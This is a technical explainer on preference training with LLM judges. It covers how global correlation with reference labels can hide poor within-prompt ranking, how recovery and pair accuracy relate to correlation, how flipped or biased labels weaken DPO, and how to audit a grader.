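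This may not matter much in practice. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had a judge rate the reasoning in pairs of mathematical solutions from 1 to 5 on several qualities, then trained on the pairs whose ratings differed most. Training on the top 5,000 pairs matched or beat training on all 16,500. Selecting pairs by whether each step followed from the one before worked most reliably. However, the pairs came from models with 32 billion and 3 billion parameters, so most of the differences in ratings probably reflected real differences in reasoning.

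Some methods need no pairs at all. *KTO* (2024), short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, trains on single answers marked good or bad. The loss for each answer is a constant minus the value

$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta[h(y) - z_0]\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is good} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta[z_0 - h(y)]\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad} \end{cases}$$

where λ_D and λ_U set the importance of good and bad examples. The reference point z₀ is an estimate of how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and all the examples in a small batch share it. Since those examples come from different prompts, nothing in the loss subtracts the level of a particular prompt.

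*KTO* suggests turning ratings into labels with a threshold. With a threshold of 6 in the example above, a 7 on an easy prompt is labeled good even though it is below average for that prompt. A 5.9 on a hard prompt is labeled bad, so training lowers its probability even though it is one of the policy's better attempts.

The problem here comes from the labels rather than the loss. In its experiments, *KTO* labels the chosen answer of each preference pair as good and the rejected one as bad, so the labels still come from a comparison within the prompt. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school math problems, a model trained this way on UltraFeedback scored 53.5, against 40.0 with DPO. Keeping only one answer from each pair still gave 50.0.

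### Delta learning: good training from mediocre answers

If DPO uses only the direction of each comparison, pairs of mediocre answers should still be useful as long as the better one is marked. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, starting with a deliberately trivial measure of quality, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings on average. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings to two raised the average to 81.1, with nearly every word a heading. When the pairs were reversed, the average fell to 1.1, and when both answers had the same number of headings, it stayed almost unchanged at 6.1. The policy learned the direction of the difference and went far past both examples, so it can also go far wrong when the direction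 is wrong.

Their main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model that had finished supervised fine-tuning but not preference training. In the standard Tülu 3 recipe, strong models, some with over 70 billion parameters, answer about 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o scores the answers, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took the answers from two small models of the same family. Instead of using a grader, they always marked the larger model's answer as chosen.

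| Preference data | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| The same Qwen 3B and 1.5B answers, labelled by GPT-4o | 62.9 |
| Standard Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |

The best small pair did as well as the standard data, although GPT-4o scored its chosen answers lower (3.98 out of 5, against 4.44). Qwen 2.5 3B itself averages 57.5 on these benchmarks, about the same as the starting model. When GPT-4o relabelled the pairs, it agreed with the size rule on 80.5 percent of them, so the method worked despite a fair number of questionable labels.

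Two controls support the idea that the gains came from the comparison between answers. In the first, Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback all answers by models about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate the remaining chosen answers lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5. In the second, they trained the same model to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. This raised its average from 63.9 to 64.3, while training with the preferences reversed lowered it to 63.2. These last two changes are small but in the expected direction.

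The absolute quality of the answers still matters. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Gains grew with the difference in quality between the paired answers until it reached about 0.55 on the five-point scale, then levelled off. But pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion one left the policy worse than before training. Training lowered the probability of both answers in those pairs, and Geng and colleagues suspect that this hurt the policy because even the rejected answers were much better than its own.

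*Olmo 3* (2025) later used delta learning for a full-scale model, but the results do not carry over everywhere. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), training on answers from a pair of search models, with 7 and 3 billion parameters, lowered a stronger model's score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a question-answering benchmark. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) found a broader failure in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. When they trained OLMo2-1B-SFT on its original preference data, which had answers from many models and labels from a judge, its average score rose by 4.8 points. When they instead used answers from one larger and one smaller model, the average change over several such pairs was −0.14 points.

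Their explanation is that two models differ in habits as well as quality. If a stylistic feature appears in a share p_c of the larger model's answers and p_r of the smaller's, then the feature alone predicts the label with accuracy

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80 percent of its answers and the smaller in 30 percent, a policy can get 75 percent of the labels right from bullet points alone. More data does not help, because this difference in formatting is present throughout the dataset.

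When a grader ranks several samples from one policy, both answers in a pair come from a model with the same habits, so bullet points predict the label only if the grader favours them or if better answers tend to have them. But the grader has no rule as simple as model size for picking the better answer. The delta learning experiments therefore support the claim that a comparison can matter more than the quality of the answers, but they don't test whether a grader can make that comparison among a policy's own samples.

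An experiment by Lee and colleagues comes closer, since both answers in each pair came from one model, Nemotron-4B. They trained the larger Nemotron-8B on pairs of solutions to 3,500 mathematics problems. Training it to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones worked best, raising its mathematics score from about 71.1 to 73.0, but training it on the reverse preference also raised the score a little. On science and engineering questions, the model scored 57.3 with the right order and 56.6 with the reversed order. Since training on opposite labels improved the mathematics score in both cases, some of the gain probably came from a general effect of the training or from noise in the benchmarks. Lee and colleagues suggest that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. If so, a label based on correctness alone may often mark the worse solution as the better one.

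## How can a grader agree with the truth overall and still rank answers badly?

Developers usually check an LLM judge by having people score a sample of answers and correlating their scores with the judge's. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of scores rise together in a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) lists correlation with human ratings among the standard tests, and points out that model training needs reliable individual judgements as much as good overall agreement. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) is a typical example. Its judge's scores on 100 outputs correlated with human ratings at 0.88 for factuality and 0.86 for fluency, which the paper takes as proof that the judge is reliable. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges and looked more closely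 only at the 36 with a correlation of at least 0.80.

A *global correlation* is a correlation over all answers to all prompts. A grader can raise it by giving higher scores to answers on prompts that tend to get good answers, but that part of the score cancels out in preference training.

### Two graders on two prompts

Suppose trusted reviewers score two answers to an easy prompt 9 and 8, and two answers to a hard prompt 3 and 2.

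| | Easy prompt | Hard prompt | Global correlation with the reviewers | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 9, 8 | 3, 2 | | |
| First grader | 8, 9 | 2, 3 | 0.95 | 0 of 2 |
| Second grader | 3, 2 | 9, 8 | −0.95 | 2 of 2 |

The first grader ranks both pairs backwards, but its correlation is still 0.95 because the six-point difference between the prompts outweighs the one-point differences within them. The second grader scores the prompts in the wrong order but ranks every pair correctly. A developer who chose by correlation would keep the first grader, and DPO would then train on two pairs that are both labeled wrong.

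If the reviewers had scored only one answer per prompt, as in some checks, the developer could not have found this out.

### Splitting the correlation

Write *S* for the grader's score and *O* for the reference label, and split each into the prompt's average and a remainder, as in the previous section:

$$S(x,y) = a_S(x) + e_S(x,y), \qquad O(x,y) = a_O(x) + e_O(x,y)$$

Within each prompt the remainders average to zero, so they have no correlation with the prompt averages. The covariance of scores and labels therefore has only two parts:

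$$\mathrm{Cov}(S,O) = \mathrm{Cov}(a_S,a_O) + \mathrm{Cov}(e_S,e_O)$$

Let b_S be the share of the variance in the grader's scores that lies between prompts, and b_O the same share for the labels. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

$$r_{\text{global}} = r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{b_S\, b_O} \;+\; r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-b_S)(1-b_O)}$$

The letter *r*, used earlier for a score, stands for a correlation here. The first correlation on the right, r_between, compares the grader's prompt averages with the true ones. The second, r_within, compares the remainders. This *within-prompt correlation* measures whether the grader scores an answer above its prompt's average when the answer really is above average.

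For the first grader in the table, 36/37 of the variance lies between prompts, both in its own scores and in the reviewers' scores. Its r_between is 1 and its r_within is −1, so the formula gives 36/37 − 1/37, or 0.95.

The square roots set how much each skill counts. When most of the variance lies between prompts, r_within has so little weight that almost any value of it barely changes the total. Landesberg sketches a proof that any global correlation between 0 and 1 is compatible with any level of success at picking the best answer, from chance to perfect.

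The sociologist W. S. Robinson described a closely related problem in 1950, when he compared literacy with foreign birth in the United States. *Irrationality in humans and creativity in AI* recounts that states with more foreign-born residents had higher literacy rates, even though foreign-born individuals were less likely to be literate. The usual explanation is that immigrants tended to settle in states where literacy was already high. Epidemiologists, who often have figures only for whole regions, use the term "ecological fallacy" for inferring an individual relationship from such averages, and *What can ecological studies tell us about death?* credits Robinson with the first mathematical treatment. In grading, prompts correspond to states and answers to residents. Unlike Robinson's state averages, the global correlation contains some information about individual answers, though possibly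 very little.

### How a judge did on 5,000 prompts

In a March 2026 preprint, Landesberg measured the two correlations on real answers to 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. Each prompt has four ordinary answers. Llama 3.3 70B wrote two of them under the same system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question) and a third under a different one. A larger Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, wrote the fourth. The judge, listed in the paper as GPT-5, scored each answer separately from 0 to 100. Each answer also has a reference label between 0 and 1.

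Correlations say little about what a developer gains by using the judge, so the paper also reports *recovery*:

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{V_J - V_R}{V_B - V_R}$$

Here V_J is the average label of the judge's favourite answers, V_R that of randomly chosen answers, and V_B that of the best answers. The numerator is the average gain over a random choice from taking the judge's favourite, and the denominator is the gain from taking the best answer. For one prompt, suppose the four answers about floating ice have true scores of 9 for A, 7 for B, 1 for C and 3 for D. A random choice scores 5 on average, and the best answer scores 9. A judge that picks B recovers half of the possible gain, (7 − 5)/(9 − 5). If the judge picks C, the confident false answer, recovery is −100 percent.

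| Measure | Result | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Global correlation | 0.47 | 0 |
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.27 | 0 |
| Right order, among pairs with different scores | 67.6% | 50% |
| Best of four picked (top-1 accuracy) | 31.6% | 25% |
| Recovery | 21.0% | 0% |

Sampling error is small with 5,000 prompts, with a 95 percent confidence interval for recovery of 18.9 to 23.3 percent. Part of the loss comes from ties, since the judge gave equal scores to about two-thirds of the pairs. The judge also understated the differences it detected. When one answer's label was 10 points higher than that of another answer to the same prompt, the judge's score was on average only 1.8 points higher, with both on a 100-point scale.

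The possible gains were modest. Other figures in the paper imply that a random choice among the four answers would score about 0.76, the judge's choice about 0.78 and the best answer about 0.85. Using this judge for best-of-4 would have required three extra answers and four gradings per prompt for a gain of about 0.02.

### What the 0.47 is made of

Prompt averages accounted for 74 percent of the variance in the judge's scores and 81 percent of the variance in the labels. Landesberg doesn't put these shares into the formula, but doing so gives r_between a weight of √(0.74 × 0.81), or 0.77, and r_within a weight of √(0.26 × 0.19), or 0.22. The judge's r_within of 0.27 therefore contributes 0.27 × 0.22, or about 0.06, to the overall correlation of 0.47. The other 0.41 comes from agreement about which prompts get good answers, and implies an r_between of 0.53.

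The same weights show how imaginary graders would do on these answers.

| Grader | r_between | r_within | Global correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge in the benchmark | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Same agreement on averages, random order within prompts | 0.53 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Random averages, perfect agreement within prompts | 0 | 1 | 0.22 |
| True averages, random order within prompts | 1 | 0 | 0.77 |
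| True averages, exactly reversed within prompts | 1 | −1 | 0.55 |

The ideal grader for preference training, in the third row, has the lowest global correlation, while the worst possible one, in the last row, has a higher correlation than the real judge. The extreme case is a grader that gives every answer its prompt's true average score. All the variance in its scores lies between prompts, so b_S is 1, the second term is zero, and its correlation with the labels is √0.81, or 0.90. It would pass the 0.80 requirement in *Judge's Verdict*, but it could not supply any preference pairs because all its scores for a prompt are tied.

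Some questions are so hard or unclear that every model answers them poorly, and a judge that scores all those answers low may well be right. Landesberg names topic and the style or length of the answers as other things that can shift all the scores for a prompt together. But developers can't turn these score differences between prompts into preference pairs.

The global correlation can also rise without any change in the order of the answers. Landesberg adjusted five judges' scores to fit the labels better, using a curve that never puts a lower score above a higher one. The global correlation rose by 23 percent on average, while recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points. A developer who adjusted a grader's scores this way would see a better validation figure but get almost exactly the same pairs.

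### Why one bad answer flatters the grader

The dataset also has a fifth answer to each prompt, which Llama 3.3 70B wrote under instructions to be unhelpful. Landesberg left it out of the main analysis. Adding it back raised the global correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, the share of untied pairs in the right order from 67.6 to 88.2 percent, and recovery from 21.0 to 67.2 percent. These figures rose because the judge put an ordinary answer above the unhelpful one 98.2 percent of the time. It was no better at telling the four ordinary answers apart.

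The split into two correlations does not help here, because the bad answer differs from the others within the prompt. Recovery rises because the bad answer lowers the value of a random choice. In the main analysis, a random choice is worth about 0.76, the judge's choice about 0.78 and the best answer about 0.85, so the judge recovers about 22 percent. If the bad answer is worth 0.15, a random choice among all five is worth 0.64. A judge that avoids the bad answer but otherwise chooses as before then recovers (0.78 − 0.64)/(0.85 − 0.64), or 67 percent.

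Ties exaggerate the effect on the order of pairs. Five answers make ten pairs, six of them between ordinary answers. The judge tied most of those six, and tied pairs don't count. The published percentages imply that pairs of ordinary answers made up only about a third of the pairs that counted.

So a within-prompt figure applies only to answers like those the grader will judge in training. A grader could do very well on pairs from a pool of large and small models, like the one used for Apertus 1.5, and still rank samples from a single policy badly.

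Another weakness of testing on pairs from different models is that a grader can do well without reading the answers. Geng and colleagues' rule of preferring the larger model's answer agreed with GPT-4o on most such pairs. So using comparisons instead of scores isn't enough to make a check sound. Landesberg shows that the covariance between two sets of pairwise verdicts splits into between-prompt and within-prompt parts, just as it does for scores.

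### Where the reference labels came from

The labels in a Chatbot Arena benchmark came from an existing dataset rather than from the site's users, who vote on the answers they see. The dataset's prompts and five sources of answers match those described in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), where GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. The benchmark therefore measures how closely a judge agrees with GPT-5 rather than with people.

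This makes the identity of the judge puzzling. If GPT-5 was also the judge, the 0.47 is GPT-5's agreement with itself, which seems far too low. GPT-5.2, a later version, reached 0.87 on 500 prompts, and GPT-5 had a recovery of 79.8 percent in a 40-prompt pilot elsewhere in Landesberg's paper. Landesberg also reports running the judge at temperature 0, which Landesberg and Narayan say was not available for GPT-5 when they ran their experiment. Their judge was GPT-4.1-nano, a much cheaper model. In a separate test by Landesberg, GPT-4.1-nano had a global correlation of 0.49 and a within-prompt correlation of 0.29, almost the same as the main results, but its recovery was only 2 percent.

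So the main results quite possibly come from GPT-4.1-nano, though the two papers don't settle this. The global and within-prompt correlations differ whichever model produced the scores, but the 21 percent figure is poor evidence of how well GPT-5 grades.

The labels are also noisy. GPT-5 scored each answer once at temperature 1.0, so a second run would have given somewhat different labels. Averaging over a prompt's answers partly cancels this noise, but comparing two answers does not, so the noise does more harm to the within-prompt correlation. The size of this effect is unknown. If half of the within-prompt variance in the labels were noise, even a grader that scored every answer at its true quality would reach a within-prompt correlation of only √0.5, about 0.71. It would also fall short of full recovery, because an answer would sometimes get the highest label by luck. Some of the judge's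 apparent ranking errors are therefore probably errors in the labels.

### Mathematics, and samples from one model

The replication on mathematics problems avoids both difficulties with the labels because a solution is either correct or incorrect. Landesberg used 512 prompts with 32 candidate solutions each. The global correlation was 0.38, the within-prompt correlation was 0.30, and recovery was 30 percent.

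The two correlations are closer together than in the main benchmark, as the formula predicts. Only 30 percent of the variance in correctness lay between prompts, compared with 81 percent for the Chatbot Arena labels. A grader that scored solutions only by how often their problem gets solved could reach a global correlation of at most √0.30, or 0.55, while its counterpart in the main benchmark could reach 0.90. The global correlation is therefore a better guide to ranking ability for tasks like this. But the judge still missed 70 percent of the possible gain, so vague questions and a model's preferences don't fully explain weak ranking.

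Neither dataset quite matches the case of a policy learning from its own samples. In the main benchmark, only two of the four answers come from the same model under the same instructions. Landesberg ran a pilot closer to that case, in which Llama 3.3 70B wrote all four answers, GPT-4.1-mini judged them and GPT-5.2 supplied the labels. The global correlation was 0.70, higher than in the main benchmark, but the within-prompt correlation was 0.29. The judge picked the best answer 27.4 percent of the time, and recovery was 2.2 percent.

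The pilot had only 24 prompts, so these alarming numbers may owe a lot to chance. Random guessing would usually find the best answer on 2 to 10 of them, and a moderately good judge could easily do no better than this one did. The main benchmark had nearly the same within-prompt correlation but ten times the recovery, which also suggests that chance played a large part. The problem may still be worse with a single model, because its samples tend to resemble one another more than answers from different models do. This leaves less variance within prompts and gives r_within even less weight in the global figure.

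Landesberg did not train a model on these scores, but he expects a judge with weak within-prompt agreement to make training noisier or slower.

### When overall agreement is the right test

Ranking whole models depends on averages. If a judge prefers the better model's answer on only 55 percent of questions, the better model will still rank higher over 1,000 independent questions about 999 times in 1,000, because the errors largely cancel. But if the same judge labeled 1,000 preference pairs, it would get about 450 wrong.

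Landesberg and Narayan found that a judge's raw average scores ranked pairs of their five answer sources correctly 90.9 percent of the time. One source was deliberately bad, which made four of the ten comparisons easy. Averaging also improves agreement with human labels. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) had people and LLM judges rate 300 answers on five traits. On single answers, the correlation between human and LLM ratings ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. It was substantially higher when the ratings were averaged for each model.

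But averaging removes only errors that vary from one answer to the next. Landesberg and Narayan adjusted their judge's scores to match GPT-5's on ordinary answers, but the adjusted scores for deliberately bad answers were still 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. The source of those bad answers was so far behind that it still ranked last, but a smaller bias of this kind could reverse the order of two closely matched models, no matter how many prompts the test had.

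Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, give the strongest case for trusting a judge on averages. They had gpt-oss-20b compare pairs of models' answers on five benchmarks with known answers, without seeing the solutions, and used the Bradley-Terry formula to rank the models from the results. On four of the benchmarks, between 6 and 9 percent of model pairs were in a different order from the ranking by accuracy. On the fifth, SimpleQA, which tests factual knowledge, the figure was 20 percent, compared with 38 percent when the same judge marked each answer right or wrong.

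The individual comparisons were much less reliable than the rankings. In almost 60 percent of them, both answers were correct or both were incorrect, so the judge could not choose between them on correctness. Remeli and Hardt found that repetition after the final answer influenced the judge in these cases. The judge still ranked the models well because the more accurate model tended to win even these comparisons. Preference training on the same verdicts, however, could teach a policy to repeat itself.

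## How good must the ranking be, and how can it be checked?

To judge whether a within-prompt correlation as low as 0.27 is good enough, a developer needs to know how many preference pairs will be wrong and how much they will hurt training. A simple statistical model gives a fair estimate of the share of wrong pairs, and experiments with deliberately corrupted labels give an idea of the damage.

### From a correlation to a share of correct pairs

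Suppose that true quality and the grader's scores both follow bell curves within each prompt, and rescale each to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A score is then part quality and part noise:

$$S = rO + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z$$

Here O is the answer's quality, Z is independent noise with the same bell curve, and r is the within-prompt correlation. Landesberg uses this model to work out recovery. Answers with score S have an average quality of rS, so the grader's favourite has an average quality of r times the highest score. Scores and quality follow the same curve, so the highest score is on average as large as the highest quality. A random choice is worth 0, and therefore

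$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{r\,\mathbb{E}[\max O] - 0}{\mathbb{E}[\max O] - 0} = r$$

This holds for any number of answers. Landesberg applies the model only to best-of-n, but it extends to preference pairs. The pair figures below are calculated from that extension, not measured.

If a rule picks pairs by the grader's scores, the chosen answer's average lead in quality is r times its lead in score. When a perfect grader pairs the highest of four samples with the lowest, the chosen answer leads by 2.06 standard deviations on average. With r at 0.27, the average lead is 0.56 standard deviations.

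The share of correctly ordered pairs takes one more step. For two random answers, the difference in score and the difference in quality also have correlation r. They behave like the shadows of one random arrow on two lines that meet at an angle of arccos(r). One shadow is positive and the other negative when the arrow's own line falls between the perpendiculars to the two lines. The perpendiculars also meet at an angle of arccos(r), so this has probability arccos(r)/π. The grader therefore orders the pair correctly with probability

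$$P(\text{right}) = 1 - \frac{\arccos r}{\pi} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

For the highest-scoring answer against the lowest, the probability depends on the range R between their scores:

$$P(\text{right}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{rR}{\sqrt{2(1-r^2)}}\right)\right]$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Within-prompt correlation | Random pair in the right order | Highest against lowest of four in the right order |
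|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 58.7% | 65.6% |
| 0.42 | 63.8% | 74.1% |
| 0.70 | 74.7% | 89.0% |

The same formula run backwards gives demanding targets. To order 90 percent of random pairs correctly, a grader needs a within-prompt correlation of 0.95.

### Five real judges

Landesberg tested five judges on the same 500 prompts, leaving out a few with missing scores. The table's last column is again calculated from the model.

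| Judge | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery | Highest-against-lowest pairs in the right order (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 69.4% | 89% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 43.6% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.42 | 47.7% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.27 | 23.8% | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.23 | 18.6% | 63% |

The rule that recovery equals r is off by 3.5 percentage points on average and by 5.7 at most. Chance could explain all five misses, because sampling error in recovery with 500 prompts is probably about 7 points either way, judging by the interval in the 5,000-prompt benchmark. In that larger benchmark, which is a stricter test, the rule overestimated recovery. It predicted 27 percent, but the judge reached 21 percent, with an interval whose upper end was 23.3 percent.

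Landesberg also publishes a curve showing the correlation needed to reach a given recovery in best-of-4. On this curve, 25 percent recovery requires a correlation of 0.17, 50 percent requires 0.42, 75 percent requires 0.76 and 90 percent requires 0.92. The upper half agrees with the simple rule, but the lower half overestimates the judges' recovery. Interpolating between its points gives about 35 percent recovery at a correlation of 0.27, while the two judges with that correlation recovered 21 and 24 percent.

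Landesberg suggests that best-of-4 selection becomes useful in practice at a correlation of around 0.4. That seems reasonable as a rough minimum, although the two judges with correlations closest to 0.4 recovered a little less than half of the possible gain. However, nobody has shown that preference training needs the same correlation.

### Where the rule breaks down

GPT-4.1-nano had a within-prompt correlation of 0.29 and a recovery of 2 percent. Landesberg reports neither a sample size nor a tie rate with that result, so chance may partly explain it, but ties could also produce a low recovery despite a positive correlation. Suppose four answers have true scores of 9, 7, 5 and 3, and a judge gives them 8, 8, 8 and 3. The correlation is 0.77 because the judge identified the worst answer. But it has to choose at random among the other three, whose true scores average 7. A random choice among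 all four would average 6 and the best answer scores 9, so the judge recovers only 1 of the 3 possible points, or 33 percent.

Landesberg calculated that, with the judge's noise held fixed, recovery fell from 57.6 percent with continuous scores to 54.9 percent with 20 possible scores, 51.1 with ten, and 40.8 with five. But a judge may not use all the scores available to it. The judge in the main benchmark could give any whole number from 0 to 100 but gave only about 20 different scores.

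These ties do less harm to preference training. In the example, pairing the highest-scored sample with the lowest still produces a correct pair, an 8 over the 3. The judge in the main benchmark ordered 67.6 percent of its untied pairs correctly, more than the 58.7 percent that the model predicts for a correlation of 0.27. If every tied pair counts as half right, the figure drops to 55.2 percent. A developer who discards ties gets more accurate labels but far fewer of them.

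Recovery can also be much higher than the correlation. On 300 prompts from RewardBench 2, a judge had a correlation of 0.63 and a recovery of 86.7 percent. Most prompts in that benchmark have one correct answer and three incorrect ones, so their labels don't follow a bell curve. If the labels are 1, 0, 0 and 0 and a judge gives scores of 9, 7, 4 and 1, it picks the correct answer, but the correlation is only 0.71 because it scored three equally wrong answers differently.

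The correlation is therefore a useful summary, but a developer who has labelled several answers per prompt can measure the outcome directly. This outcome is recovery for best-of-n and, for preference training, the share of correct pairs under the pairing rule the developer intends to use.

### What wrong labels do to DPO

Suppose that every pair has the same chance f of a reversed label, whatever the answers contain. At the first step of DPO, a reversed label produces exactly the opposite update. If g is the average update with correct labels, the average with flips is

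$$(1-f)\,g + f\,(-g) = (1-2f)\,g$$

When a fraction f of the labels is reversed, 1−2f of the signal remains. That leaves 60 percent of the signal with 20 percent of labels reversed, 40 percent with 30 percent reversed, and 20 percent with 40 percent reversed. The updates from individual pairs still vary as much as before, so training takes roughly 1/(1−2f)² times as many pairs to learn the same direction equally well. This is about 3 times as many pairs with 20 percent of labels reversed, 6 times with 30 percent, and 25 times with 40 percent.

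Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, describe where training ends up. If p is the true probability that the first answer wins, DPO with flipped labels aims for

$$(1-f)\,p + f\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2f)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

A flip rate f of 20 percent makes an 88 percent preference look like a 73 percent one. The loss is then lowest when the gap between the two log-ratios is about 1/β instead of 2/β. The policy still moves in the right direction as long as f is below one half, but it learns a weaker preference.

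If a developer knows the flip rate, a modified loss can undo the shrinkage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives the standard version, often called robust DPO or rDPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-f)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w,y_l) - f\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2f}$$

The second term subtracts what the reversed labels are expected to contribute. Dividing by the denominator restores the signal to full size but also increases the variance. At f = 0.5 the denominator is zero and the labels carry no information.

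All of this assumes that the grader's errors are unrelated to the content of the answers. If a grader tends to err in favour of longer answers, for example, the errors do not cancel, and the policy learns to write longer answers as well as better ones. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) simulated both kinds of error with a known correct direction of learning. With correct labels, the angle between the learned direction and the correct one was about 0.15. Random label flips raised it to 0.38 for DPO, because noisy data make any estimate less precise. Flips that depended on an irrelevant feature raised it to 0.59, and robust DPO did not reduce it.

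Adding a small number of human labels does little to correct a grader's bias. Mixing 500 human labels with 9,500 from the grader still leaves the bias in 95 percent of the data.

In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) instead use the human labels to estimate the grader's bias. They have the grader label the human-labelled pairs too, compute the DPO loss under both sets of labels, and subtract the average difference from the loss on the large AI-labelled set. If the human-labelled answers came from a different model, they also reweight the pairs to match the policy's own answers. For summarization, dialogue and writing with a given sentiment, they report results close to those of training on human labels alone.

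### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

 

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) fine-tuned a 770-million-parameter model for two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and dialogue. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and they grouped these into four random pairs. They treated the preferences of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as correct, then corrupted between 5 and 50 percent of its labels before training with DPO. They measured the win rate, which is the share of prompts on which the reward model preferred the trained policy's answer to the starting model's.

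The win rate fell faster as the labels got worse. Ten more points of noise lowered it by less than ten points when the noise rate was below 30 percent, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40 percent. The policy still beat the starting model with 45 percent of labels wrong, but did worse than it at 50 percent, where the labels were random.

A grader with a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 would get about 25 percent of random pairs wrong. According to these results, a few more errors at that level do little harm. At a correlation of 0.27, the grader would get 41 percent wrong, and small changes in its accuracy would matter a great deal. Pairing the highest-scored sample with the lowest would reduce that error rate to 34 percent. The exact percentages are unlikely to carry over to today's much larger models, but the shape of the curve may.

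Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of noise. One adds bell-curve errors to the true scores, much like the model above, and at the same noise rate it did about as much harm as random flips. None of the three favoured a feature such as length, so the experiment did not test the effect of systematic errors.

A higher β did not protect the policy, and more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, made things worse. Removing pairs with small quality gaps helped, except against random flips, which are as common among clear pairs as among close ones. But Gao and colleagues measured those gaps with the same reward model that determined which response was truly better. A developer has only the grader's own margins, so the benefit in practice is probably smaller.

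Wang and colleagues repeated the test on newer models with human-labelled data, using GPT-5 to judge how often the trained policy beat its starting point. They compared DPO with their own loss, unbiased DPO, which gives almost no weight to a pair when the policy strongly favours the response labelled worse.

| Model and task | DPO with 0, 20 and 40% added flips | Unbiased DPO with 0, 20 and 40% added flips |
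|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, dialogue | 85.4, 80.4, 69.8 | 90.8, 90.4, 85.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | 72.2, 64.6, 56.1 | 86.3, 85.3, 77.2 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, dialogue | 75.4, 68.2, 58.2 | 83.4, 81.2, 73.0 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, summaries | 73.9, 65.4, 54.5 | 84.6, 83.0, 71.3 |

The original labels already contained errors, so the true noise rates are higher than the column headings suggest. If a quarter of the human labels were wrong to begin with, flipping 40 percent of all labels at random would leave 45 percent wrong. Still, the Llama model did at least as well with the new loss and 40 percent added flips as with plain DPO and no added flips, so whether labels are good enough apparently depends on the loss.

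Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs and compared each result with DPO on the unaltered labels, so a score of 50 means no loss. With 10, 20 and 30 percent of labels flipped, DPO scored 45.9, 41.7 and 34.5. Robust DPO, which received the true flip rate, scored 49.4, 46.6 and 40.0. Their method, which gives less weight to pairs whose labels conflict with the policy, scored 53.4, 53.7 and 55.1. A rival method from *PLC-DPO* (2026) did equally well.

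The grader's errors still matter, because these results came from labels flipped at random. The methods work by finding labels that conflict with what the policy has learned from the rest of the data. When a bias runs through the whole dataset, the policy learns it, and the biased labels no longer conflict with what it has learned. In the simulation with feature-dependent flips, the new method reduced the angle only from 0.59 to 0.57. Corrected losses don't always prevent the damage from random flips either. *CompassDPO* (2026) flipped up to 30 percent of the labels in a safety dataset. Every method got worse as the flips increased, and robust DPO only slowed the decline.

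### How to audit a grader

An audit should reproduce the comparisons the grader will make in training. The developer draws prompts at random from the training set and samples several answers to each from the policy about to be trained, at the planned temperature. Answers from other models would make the test too easy. The grader scores these answers with its final instructions and settings. People or a reliable checking program then label every answer without seeing the scores.

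Next, the developer subtracts each prompt's average score from its scores and its average label from its labels, then correlates the results. The developer should also record the tie rate, recovery, and the share of correct pairs under the planned pairing rule and filters.

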